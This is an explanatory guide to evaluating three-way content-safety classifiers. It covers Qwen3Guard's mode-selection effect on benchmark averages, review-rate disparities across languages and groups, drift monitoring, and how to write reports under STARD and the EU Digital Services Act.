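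### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

The guard model Qwen3Guard labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. To compare it with classifiers that have only two labels, its developers count "controversial" as either unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, few of the training examples were naturally controversial, so the developers used disagreement between models to assign the label. They split the training data in half. On each half they trained a strict model and a loose one by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then used the pair to label the other half. Items on which the two models disagreed were labelled controversial. The developers then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct the labels.

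(The description of the pair contradicts itself. It first explains that adding safe examples makes a model more permissive, and then describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples.)

"Controversial" therefore marks the cases where changing the training mix changes the answer. People may also disagree about some of these cases, but the method doesn't measure human disagreement directly.

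These are the F1 scores on English prompts for the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, and for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a rival with only one mode:

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard strict | Qwen3Guard loose | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
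| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

The published average for Qwen3Guard is 90.0, which uses the loose score on the first two benchmarks and the strict score on the other five. With the same mode on all seven, the average is 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below PolyGuard's. A note under the table discloses the mix, but a reader who sees only the published averages will conclude that Qwen3Guard beats PolyGuard by three points.

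Taking the better of two scores on each benchmark never gives a lower average than using either score alone, and it usually gives a higher one. Other models would benefit too. The rival models PolyGuard and NemoGuard average 87.0 and 82.9, but taking the better of their two scores on each benchmark gives an average of 88.6.

The developers also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the controversial label, which averages 85.8 on the same benchmarks. The version with the label averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 when the better mode is used for each benchmark. Neither mode alone beats the version without the label, so all of the label's benefit on these prompts comes from choosing the mode separately for each benchmark.

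Being able to choose a mode for each use can be helpful. The policy behind the Aegis labels is stricter than the one behind OpenAI's, and an operator who has read both could pick the right mode for each without seeing any test results. This is fair if the choice is based on the written policy or on labelled items outside the test set. It is unfair to choose whichever mode scores higher on the test set, because that uses the test answers to configure the model.

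For Qwen3Guard, the distinction may change the score less than it seems. The gaps on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis are between 12 and 16 points, so a modest separate sample would probably have led to the same choices. A bigger problem is that the rival models' scores weren't adjusted in the same way. Many two-way guard models produce a probability, so an evaluator could use the same separate sample to set a cut-off for each policy. Without that, the comparison doesn't show how much of the three-point lead comes from a better classifier and how much from the adjustment.

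Later evaluations list the two modes separately. In *FlexGuard* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard averages 79.7 in strict mode and 84.0 in loose mode on one group of five public benchmarks, and 87.4 and 87.6 on another group of six. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), it averages 78.9 and 87.1 on a multilingual test. But on the Qwen3Guard developers' own multilingual prompts, strict mode scores higher in every language listed and averages 83.9 to loose mode's 43.9 across 30 less common ones. To choose a mode, an operator therefore has to know how strict its policy is, or test both modes on its own labelled content, because knowing that its platform is multilingual is not enough.

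Neither mode involves a reviewer, so none of these F1 scores describes a system in which the operator sends controversial prompts to people. Comparing such systems requires the six-cell counts, which give the share of prompts that the model labels controversial. That share can't be calculated from F1, so an average of 90.0 is compatible with a review rate of 2% or 20%.

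## Checking the review rate across languages, groups and time

A review rate is an average over all the items a classifier labels. Classifier A sends 8.5% of items to human reviewers overall, but it could be sending 8.5% in every language, or very few in one language and half in another.

### One table split by language

Suppose 9,000 of A's 10,000 items are in English and 1,000 are in a second language, with a prevalence of 5% in both. The counts below add up to A's usual table.

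| Classifier A's output | English, unsafe | English, safe | Second language, unsafe | Second language, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 376 | 90 | 4 | 5 |
| Uncertain | 45 | 285 | 45 | 475 |
| Safe | 29 | 8,175 | 1 | 470 |
| Total | 450 | 8,550 | 50 | 950 |

A barely works in the second language, where it blocks only 4 of the 50 unsafe posts and sends 52% of all posts to review, compared with 3.7% in English. Yet its error rates are lower there than in English, with a miss rate of 2% instead of 6.4% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 1.1%. Both rates look better because A behaves more like the always-uncertain classifier in the second language.

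The order reverses after review. If reviewers again miss 20% of unsafe items and block 10% of safe ones, the end-to-end miss rate is 8.4% in English and 20% in the second language. The false-alarm rates are 1.4% and 5.5%, respectively. The real gap could be wider, since a platform may have fewer good reviewers for its smaller languages.

The same effect can make a classifier seem to improve over time. When the miss rate falls from one month to the next, the operator should check whether the classifier blocked a larger share of unsafe items without review. If it did not, the miss rate fell because the classifier is sending items to review that it would have missed before.

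### The same posts in English and Tamil

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues measured this effect with their hate-speech detector. They trained it on English posts and used 738 other English posts to choose the pair of cut-offs. The pair they chose had the lowest review rate while letting through at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. They then tested the detector with the same cut-offs on 3,017 posts, each in three versions (English, Tamil, and a computer-generated mix of the two).

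| | English | Tamil-English mix | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Posts treated differently from the English version | – | 26.6% | 55.7% |
| Automatic decisions that are wrong (calculated) | about 6% | about 8% | about 10% |

The detector's error rates were both lower in Tamil than in English, but only because it decided 36% of the posts instead of 86%. Its Tamil decisions were less accurate. The last row is calculated from the published rates, which imply that just under half of the posts were hateful. Sending random English posts to review until 63.7% were in review, the same share as in Tamil, would have cut the English false-flag rate to 2.9%, half the Tamil rate.

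For the mixed version, the study published how often each action changed to each other action, separately for hateful and harmless posts. Those figures imply that the share of posts sent to review rose from about 11% to 19% for hateful posts and from about 16% to 40% for harmless ones. The detector flagged about 85% of hateful posts in English but only 80% in the mix, so the fall in misses came entirely from extra reviews. The detector allowed one harmless post, "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group", in English but flagged the mixed version.

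The study calls the share of posts treated differently the flip rate. Its 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at 25.1% to 28.1% for the mix and 53.9% to 57.3% for Tamil, but the rate depends heavily on the detector. HateBERT, which the researchers used without training it for the task, sent every post to review, so it had no automatic errors and no flips. MetaHateBERT, also untuned, shows that a steady review rate doesn't prove a classifier is behaving as before. Its review rate was similar for English and the mix (46.3% and 44.3%), but 60.8% of posts got a different action and false flags rose from 2.9% to 43.6%.

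The study covers one language pair and one way of generating the mixed posts. The researchers checked 500 generated pairs by hand and removed about a quarter of the candidates, so the test may contain too few messy or ambiguous posts. They did not retune the cut-offs for Tamil, though an operator could. The English queue may also be longer than necessary, because the upper cut-off of 0.80 was the lowest they tried and it flagged 7.3% of harmless posts in the tuning set, below the 10% limit.

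### Why deferral can widen gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that deferring doubtful items often doesn't bring the largest gains where a classifier is weakest. They tested models on five datasets, including 448,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, and let each model decline the items it was least confident about. Average accuracy on the remaining items rose on every dataset. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose slowly on one dataset, went up and down on three, and fell on the fifth. On a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences, deciding only the half of the items the model was most confident about raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

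The cause is confident errors, which remain when a model declines to give its least confident answers. In one of the datasets, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It is then confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

Deferring uncertain cases can raise a classifier's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy for one group. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier judges 900 of 1,000 posts in standard English correctly, and 60 of 100 in a dialect. In standard English, deferral removes 100 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so accuracy on the remaining posts rises from 90% to 96%. In the dialect, the classifier makes most of its errors with high confidence, so deferral removes 30 right answers and only 10 wrong ones,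 and accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy still rises from 87% to 93%.

Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but spread them without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse for the worst group. The best remedy they found was to train the model to be about equally accurate for every group when it defers nothing. Deferral then helped all the groups, but this training requires knowing each training item's group.

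They left open the question of who gets deferred. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) examined it using three image models that sorted birds into waterbirds and landbirds, with each group a combination of bird and background. With a cut-off meant to decide 80% of pictures, coverage of the least-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. A different confidence score cut that gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second set of photographs, the same change raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points. These are not groups of people, but the result is a good reason not to choose a confidence score because it was fair on somebody else's data.

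Separate cut-offs for each group can control errors, but they may lengthen the review queue. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested language models on multiple-choice questions. With a single cut-off, errors exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. In the best cases, group cut-offs eliminated violations, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

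Being sent to review more often is itself a burden. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that, under UK equality law, a formally neutral uncertainty cut-off can discriminate unlawfully if it sends some groups to a slower, less consistent manual process more often. They prefer showing the human decision-maker every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, though they accept that nobody knows whether such warnings improve decisions. In a moderation queue, showing every prediction could anchor reviewers to the classifier's mistakes. The paper's cases are loans and reoffending, where delay and denial have different consequences from those of holding back a post.

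### A table for each language, harm type and period

An evaluator can find these gaps by filling in a separate six-cell table for each language, type of harm and period. Checking only broad groups isn't enough. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that deferral based on confidence falls unevenly on small groups, but fairness checks typically cover only broad ones.

Splitting results by ten languages, five types of harm and twelve months produces 600 tables, and some will look bad by chance. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten languages with an identical error rate of 10%. With 100 test items per language, the highest and lowest measured error rates differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 items, they differed by 4.6. To check whether an observed gap is larger than chance would produce, they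 shuffle the results between languages thousands of times and count how often a gap that large appears. They calculate that detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest takes about 200 items per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

Measuring a miss rate on 200 items requires 200 truly unsafe ones, which at 5% prevalence means labelling about 4,000 random items. A review rate can be measured on any 200 items, without true labels. It is therefore the easiest figure to compare across languages and a sensible place to start.

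Sabadin and colleagues also tested real guard models in eleven languages. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard flagged 23% of harmless test cases in Hindi written in Latin letters, compared with 40% to 50% in the other ten languages. Anyone who saw only the false alarms would think Hindi speakers got the best treatment. The model also missed 72% of implicitly hateful Hindi cases, more than in any other language. These figures count "controversial" as safe. Counting it as unsafe raises the flagged share of harmless Hindi cases to 68%, so the model called about 45% of them controversial. (The guard model's developers built it to check chatbot requests, not to moderate hate speech. All three researchers have roles at a company that develops harm-detection systems, though they tested none of its products.)

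The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't say how often the model answers "controversial" in each language. But when "controversial" counts as safe instead of unsafe, the largest version's F1 score falls from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic, so the model probably gives that label to a larger share of harmful prompts in Arabic than in English.

Some cells will be too small to use. Sahoo and colleagues give no error rate for a group with fewer than 25 decided items, and Salem and colleagues fall back on the broader group when there are fewer than 30. A denominator of about 30 is a reasonable minimum for printing a rate, but it is too small for drawing conclusions, since two misses among 30 unsafe items give an interval of roughly 1% to 22%. Heavy deferral also shrinks the denominators of decided-only rates. In A's second language, the decided-only miss rate of 20% comes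 from one miss among five items.

The evaluator should decide how to pool small cells before seeing the results, and should pool only similar ones. For example, the evaluator could combine Tamil-English posts with Tamil posts, or three months into a quarter. Pooling Tamil-English posts with English ones would hide the problem that the separate tables are meant to reveal. The report can often still include a cell's own review rate when its error rates are pooled, because the review rate is calculated over every item in the cell.

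### Paired tests

If the same items go through a classifier in two versions, or through two classifiers, the results are paired. Items treated the same way both times say nothing about which version sends more to review. McNemar's test therefore uses only the ones that changed. Let b be the number of items reviewed only in the first version and c the number reviewed only in the second. The test statistic is

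(b − c)² / (b + c).

If there were no real difference, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. The published rates in the Tamil-English study imply that roughly 140 posts went to review only in English and 620 only in the Tamil-English mix, which gives a statistic of about 300. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues report significant differences between English and the mix on all three of their rates. The change in false flags between English and Tamil was not significant.

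McNemar's test handles one yes-or-no question at a time. The Stuart-Maxwell test, used in *A New Statistical Approach for Comparing Algorithms for Lexicon Based Sentiment Analysis* (Machado, Ruiz and Abraham, 2019), covers all three outputs together by checking whether the overall share of any output has changed. It can't detect changes to individual items that cancel out. In one of the paper's examples, two people labelled 1,144 tweets positive, neutral or negative. One chose neutral 458 times and the other 429 times, but they both chose it for only 295 tweets.

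Bowker's test compares how often each kind of change occurs with how often its reverse does, such as safe to uncertain with uncertain to safe. It adds up McNemar's statistic over the three pairs of outputs. *Visualization for departures from symmetry with the power-divergence-type measure* (2024) gives the formula. The test still misses changes that are equally common in both directions, so the evaluator should report the flip rate with any of these tests. The evaluator should also run the tests separately on truly unsafe and truly safe items, because a change from safe to unsafe corrects a miss on an unsafe item but creates a false alarm on a safe one.

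### An alarm on the review rate

Thresholds that worked in testing can fail in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of Google's mammography system at 12 sites, where the incoming scans differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed resetting. An operator can watch for such changes by checking the review rate every day.

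The alarm limits depend on volume. If A handles 10,000 posts a day, its 8.5% review rate has a standard error of 0.28 percentage points from chance alone, and limits of three standard errors run from 7.7% to 9.3%. For a language with 200 posts a day at the same review rate, the upper limit is about 14%. Real traffic varies more than this because similar posts arrive together, so past weeks are a better guide to normal variation than the calculated standard error.

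Tight limits cause too many false alarms when there are many tables to check. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that repeated tests produce false alarms so often that engineers start to ignore the alarms or switch them off. Testing 20 languages daily at the 5% level would produce one false alarm a day on average, while a limit of three standard errors would produce one about every two and a half weeks. *KAISEN* (2026), which covers medical risk models, does not recommend a default limit. It advises setting a tolerable false-alarm rate in advance, using data from the population the system serves, and weighing that rate against the consequences of noticing a problem late.

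A gradual rise also raises a short baseline, so detecting it requires a second comparison over a longer period. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, compares each run with the previous seven days, and those seven days with the past 30. Its warning levels would be far too loose for A, because the first comparison triggers at a rise of 15 percentage points, by which time A's queue would have almost tripled.

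The alarm should cover all three outputs, because MetaHateBERT's false flags multiplied while its review rate stayed about the same. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a suitable check for language models that make decisions. The check uses a chi-squared test to compare the mix of outputs in a window of 50 items with the usual mix. Its threshold is set by simulation so that at most 5% of unchanged streams trigger an alarm.

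Invalid outputs need their own chart, separate from the one for uncertain answers. *Cervical screening under wartime*, a study of a Ukrainian laboratory from 2021 to 2025, found a rising trend in unusable samples, from 0.5% to 0.9%, and no trend in results of uncertain significance. But a test for a steady trend is poor at finding a jump that reverses, and the uncertain share jumped from 4.1% to 5.4% in 2024 before falling back to 4.5%. With over 180,000 tests a year, that jump is far larger than chance would produce.

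A fixed ceiling on the review rate is simpler but cruder. *The Role of Cytology, Histology and Molecular Pathology in the Diagnostic Process* advises keeping "undetermined significance" below about 7% to 10% of thyroid samples, so that the category isn't used for every difficult case. Classifier A's overall review rate of 8.5% would pass a 10% ceiling, even though the rate in its second language was 52%.

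When an alarm goes off, the operator should first check for software changes and failed calls, then have people label a new random sample from each output in the affected language. If the cut-offs need changing, the operator must also reset the alarm's baseline, because the old review rate no longer describes normal operation.

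## Writing the report

The published report has to contain enough for readers outside the company to check its conclusions. It is all they have, whereas an operator who gets an alarm can look up every count behind it.

### A model report for classifier A

Suppose the platform hides queued posts until someone has reviewed them. Suppose also that the evaluator ran A on 10,060 posts to get its 10,000 valid outputs. The report starts with the counts:

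| Classifier A's output | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 380 | 95 | 475 |
| Uncertain | 90 | 760 | 850 |
| Safe | 30 | 8,645 | 8,675 |
| All valid outputs | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Invalid: timed out | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Invalid: refused to judge | 8 | 12 | 20 |

A second table has everything else. "CI" marks a 95% confidence interval.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| True labels | Two annotators per post, who did not see A's output; a third settled disagreements. A later panel found 200 posts ambiguous. The counts include 60 of these as unsafe and 140 as safe. |
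| Cut-offs | 0.04 and 0.85, fixed on separate posts before the test |
| Review rate | 8.5% overall; 18% of unsafe posts (CI 15% to 22%) and 8% of safe posts (CI 7.5% to 8.6%); 3.7% in English and 52% in the second language |
| Before review, with uncertain posts counted as unsafe because the platform hides them | Miss rate 6% (30 of 500; CI 4.1% to 8.5%; bounds 6% to 24%). False-alarm rate 9% (855 of 9,500; CI 8.4% to 9.6%; bounds 1% to 9%). |
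| Evidence on reviewers | The regular team judged all 850 queued posts in its usual tool. It allowed 18 of the 90 unsafe posts (CI 13% to 29%) and blocked 76 of the 760 safe ones (CI 8% to 12%). |
| After review | Miss rate 9.6% (48 of 500; CI 7.2% to 12.5%). False-alarm rate 1.8% (171 of 9,500; CI 1.5% to 2.1%). |
| Invalid outputs | The live system allows these posts. Including them raises the miss rate to 7.8% before review (40 of 510) and 11.4% after it (58 of 510). |
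| At the expected live prevalence of 1%, per 10,000 posts | 810 reviews, which catch about 14 unsafe posts. About 10 unsafe posts get through, and about 178 safe posts stay blocked. |

For a press release, the evaluator could shorten this to "People reviewed 8.5% of posts. After review, the system had let through 9.6% of unsafe posts and blocked 1.8% of safe ones."

Invalid outputs have their own entry because even a few can matter a lot. The classifier gave invalid outputs for only 60 of 10,060 posts, but ten of those 60 were unsafe and the system let them all through, which adds almost two percentage points to the miss rate.

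A very cautious reader can combine the confidence intervals with the bounds. The upper bound of 24% on the miss rate has a confidence interval of 20% to 28%, so 28% is a reasonable worst case. The after-review figures apply only to the team that took the test.

The last entry can change a reader's opinion of the system even though it uses the same error rates as the test. After review, 73% of the posts the system blocks in the test are unsafe (452 of 623). At 1% prevalence, that falls to 34%, so about two of every three removals would be mistakes.

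### Why the six counts matter most

An evaluator with space for only one table should publish the six counts. Shinkins and colleagues ask for enough information for readers who disagree with the author's approach to recalculate the key statistics. A reader who thinks the platform will leave queued posts visible can add 90 to 30, divide by 500 and get a miss rate of 24%, whichever rule the evaluator preferred.

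Percentages often don't allow this, even when a report gives several. Suppose a report on A gives a prevalence of 5%, a review rate of 8.5%, a decided-only miss rate of 7.3% and a decided-only false-alarm rate of 1.1%. All four figures would be the same whether 10 or 300 of the 850 uncertain posts were unsafe. With 10, A missed about 36 unsafe posts and the miss rate with the queue visible is 9%. With 300, A missed about 15 and the same rate is 63%.

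Counts also show how much evidence supports a rate. A miss rate of 6% could come from 30 misses among 500 unsafe posts or from 3 among 50. In the second case, the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%.

The six counts describe only one pair of cut-offs. For tests with a continuous score, Shinkins and colleagues also want a plot of the raw results, split by true status. For A, this would be two histograms of its scores, one for unsafe posts and one for safe posts. An operator who weighs the possible outcomes differently can then estimate how A would perform at other cut-offs.

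### Misleading sentences and better ones

"Classifier A is 98.6% accurate" is true only of the 9,150 posts that A decided. A decided 90.25% of all 10,000 posts correctly. Labelling every post safe would score 95% on the full set and 95.5% on the posts that A decided, so 98.6% is less impressive than it sounds. The sentence also leaves out that A blocks only 76% of unsafe posts by itself. A better version is "A decided 91.5% of posts and got 98.6% of those right. It blocked 76% of the unsafe posts, sent 18% to reviewers and allowed 6%."

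The sentence "A misses only 6% of unsafe posts" omits the review rate. Judged by its miss rate alone, A would look even better in the second language, where it misses 2% but barely works. The evaluator could write "A allowed 6% of unsafe posts and left another 18% to reviewers, who had to check 850 posts in every 10,000."

"With human review, the system misses 6% of unsafe posts" is true only if reviewers catch every unsafe post in their queue. If the regular team has been tested, the report can give the measured result: "After review, the system missed 9.6% of unsafe posts, including 18 that reviewers allowed." If nobody has tested the reviewers, an honest report gives a range and the reason for it: "The system would miss 6% of unsafe posts with perfect reviewers and 13.2% with reviewers who miss 40% of the unsafe posts in the queue. We have not tested our reviewers."

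An error rate can also look small because its denominator is large. A's 95 false alarms are 0.95% of all posts, 1% of safe posts and 20% of the posts A blocked. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content across Facebook and Instagram were wrongly removed, and about one in ten removals was wrong. Publishing both figures is good practice, because the first alone would reassure many readers. But neither figure measures how much harmful content stayed up.

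Counting successful appeals is a poor substitute for counting false alarms. If users appealed 40 of A's 95 wrongly blocked posts and won 30 of those appeals, the operator could truthfully write that "users overturned only 6% of removals", although 20% of removals were wrong. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a real case from late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The total number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals rose, but it can't show by how much, since many people never appeal and some groups appeal more than others.

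### What medical guidelines require

Medical researchers have had a checklist for this kind of report since 2003. It is called STARD, short for Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, and Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain the 30 items of the current version. Several carry over directly to safety classifiers:

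- Item 12a asks for the cut-offs and whether the researchers fixed them in advance.
- Item 13b asks whether the people who established the true diagnosis knew the test result.
- Items 15 and 16 ask how the researchers handled indeterminate results and missing data.
- Item 19 asks for a diagram of what happened to every participant.
- Items 23 and 24 ask for a table of test results against true status, and for confidence intervals.

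The diagram for A would start with 10,060 posts and split off the 60 with invalid outputs. Of the rest, A blocks 475, allows 8,675 and sends 850 to reviewers, who block 148 and allow 702.

Item 15 covers how researchers handled indeterminate results but doesn't prescribe a method, so researchers who dropped them all can comply just by saying so. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* also encourages authors to always report how often such results occurred and why. In some tests, up to 40% of results are indeterminate.

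In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published a version of STARD for AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It adds AI-specific items, which make the checklist longer. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such guidelines, lists this length and a lack of detailed instructions for authors as possible barriers to its use.

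A longer checklist is a concern because researchers often ignored the shorter one. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews that had checked published studies against the original STARD. Only 400 of 1,156 studies (35%) adequately reported whether they had any inconclusive results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the item differently.

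A later survey gives no sign of improvement. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies published in the journal *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% explained how they handled indeterminate results, and fewer than 20% included the table of results against true status. The survey covers only one journal, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the 35%. But most of the studies gave readers no table from which to recalculate the results under a different counting rule.

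### What the EU requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms in the European Union to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, with exemptions for most small companies. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set a standard form for this reporting. Platforms must give the accuracy, precision and recall of each type of moderation system and describe how they calculated the figures. Information on the accuracy of their human reviewers is optional.

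The form has no field for the six counts or for items that a classifier sends to a person. Classifier A's operator could therefore fill it in in at least three ways:

| Treatment of uncertain posts | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.6% | 80% | 92.7% |
| Counted as safe | 97.9% | 80% | 76% |
| Counted as unsafe | 91.2% | 35% | 94% |

The instructions are to give these figures "for automatically removed content", which favours the second row, but they don't mention uncertain items. The rest of the form counts restrictions on content, so a reader can't work out the review rate from it either. It would include the 475 posts that A blocked and the 148 that reviewers blocked, but not the 702 that reviewers checked and released.

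Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed the first reports on the new form, which cover the second half of 2025. These are some of the overall figures that the platforms reported:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
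| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's row shows most clearly why accuracy alone can mislead. If the three figures describe the same set of items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, and software that never removed anything would also have an accuracy of 98.9%. The recall of 0.15% could mean that YouTube leaves almost all rule-breaking videos up, or that its software mostly sends suspicious videos to human reviewers and the figure counts only what the software removed by itself. A review rate would help readers tell these two explanations apart.

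TikTok's recall looks much better, but it may measure something else. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok said automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review and that 97.6% of those decisions later proved accurate. These percentages match the recall and precision on the form exactly, so the "violating content" is probably the content that TikTok found, by software or by people. If so, a platform that found only half of its violating content could still report a recall of 94%, as long as software made 94% of the correct removals. For A, recall calculated this way would be 84% (380 of the 452 unsafe posts that the system blocks), although A catches only 76% of all unsafe posts. Shopifreaks (2026) gives a similar figure from TikTok's next report. In the first half of 2026, the company removed about 104 million uploads,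 94.1% of them without human review, but this percentage doesn't account for harmful content that TikTok missed.

Platforms complied poorly with the language rule. Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke down their figures by country instead of by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. (Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn as reporting by language in one passage and by country in another.) Country figures are a poor substitute because a national average can hide a classifier's failure in a minority language.

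Even the simple counts can conflict. Platforms also have to send a record of each moderation action to the EU's public database. YouTube's report lists 29.95 million actions that YouTube took on user content on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database has only 0.17 million of them. The two official totals differ by a factor of more than 100, which casts doubt on the European Commission's claim that the new form makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms.

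Davy calls the accuracy information published under the Act so far "essentially meaningless" and argues that the law mostly requires platforms to report how many actions they took, not whether those actions were right. The form now includes precision and recall, which are among the measures Davy wants. It still lacks a common definition of each denominator and a place to report the items that software left to people.

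### A checklist for reading someone else's report

1. Look for the six counts. If they are missing, try to reconstruct them from the rates, and treat the error rates with caution if that proves impossible.
2. Add up the counts and compare the total with the number of items tested. Any gap may consist of invalid outputs or of ambiguous items that the evaluator dropped.
3. Write the denominator beside every percentage. "Accuracy" and "recall" are not enough by themselves.
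4. Find the review rate for unsafe and safe items separately, and for each language. A low miss rate beside a high review rate may say little about the classifier.
5. Find out who supplied the true labels for the items that the classifier labelled safe. Unless someone labelled all of them or a random audit sample, the miss rate is probably unreliable.
6. Check that the evaluator fixed the cut-offs, and any choice between strict and loose modes, before seeing the test results.
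7. Check whether the reviewers took a test on items from the queue. If they didn't, recalculate the end-to-end rates with reviewers who miss 20% and then 40% of the unsafe items.
8. Recalculate the queue and the share of correct removals at the prevalence where the classifier will run.
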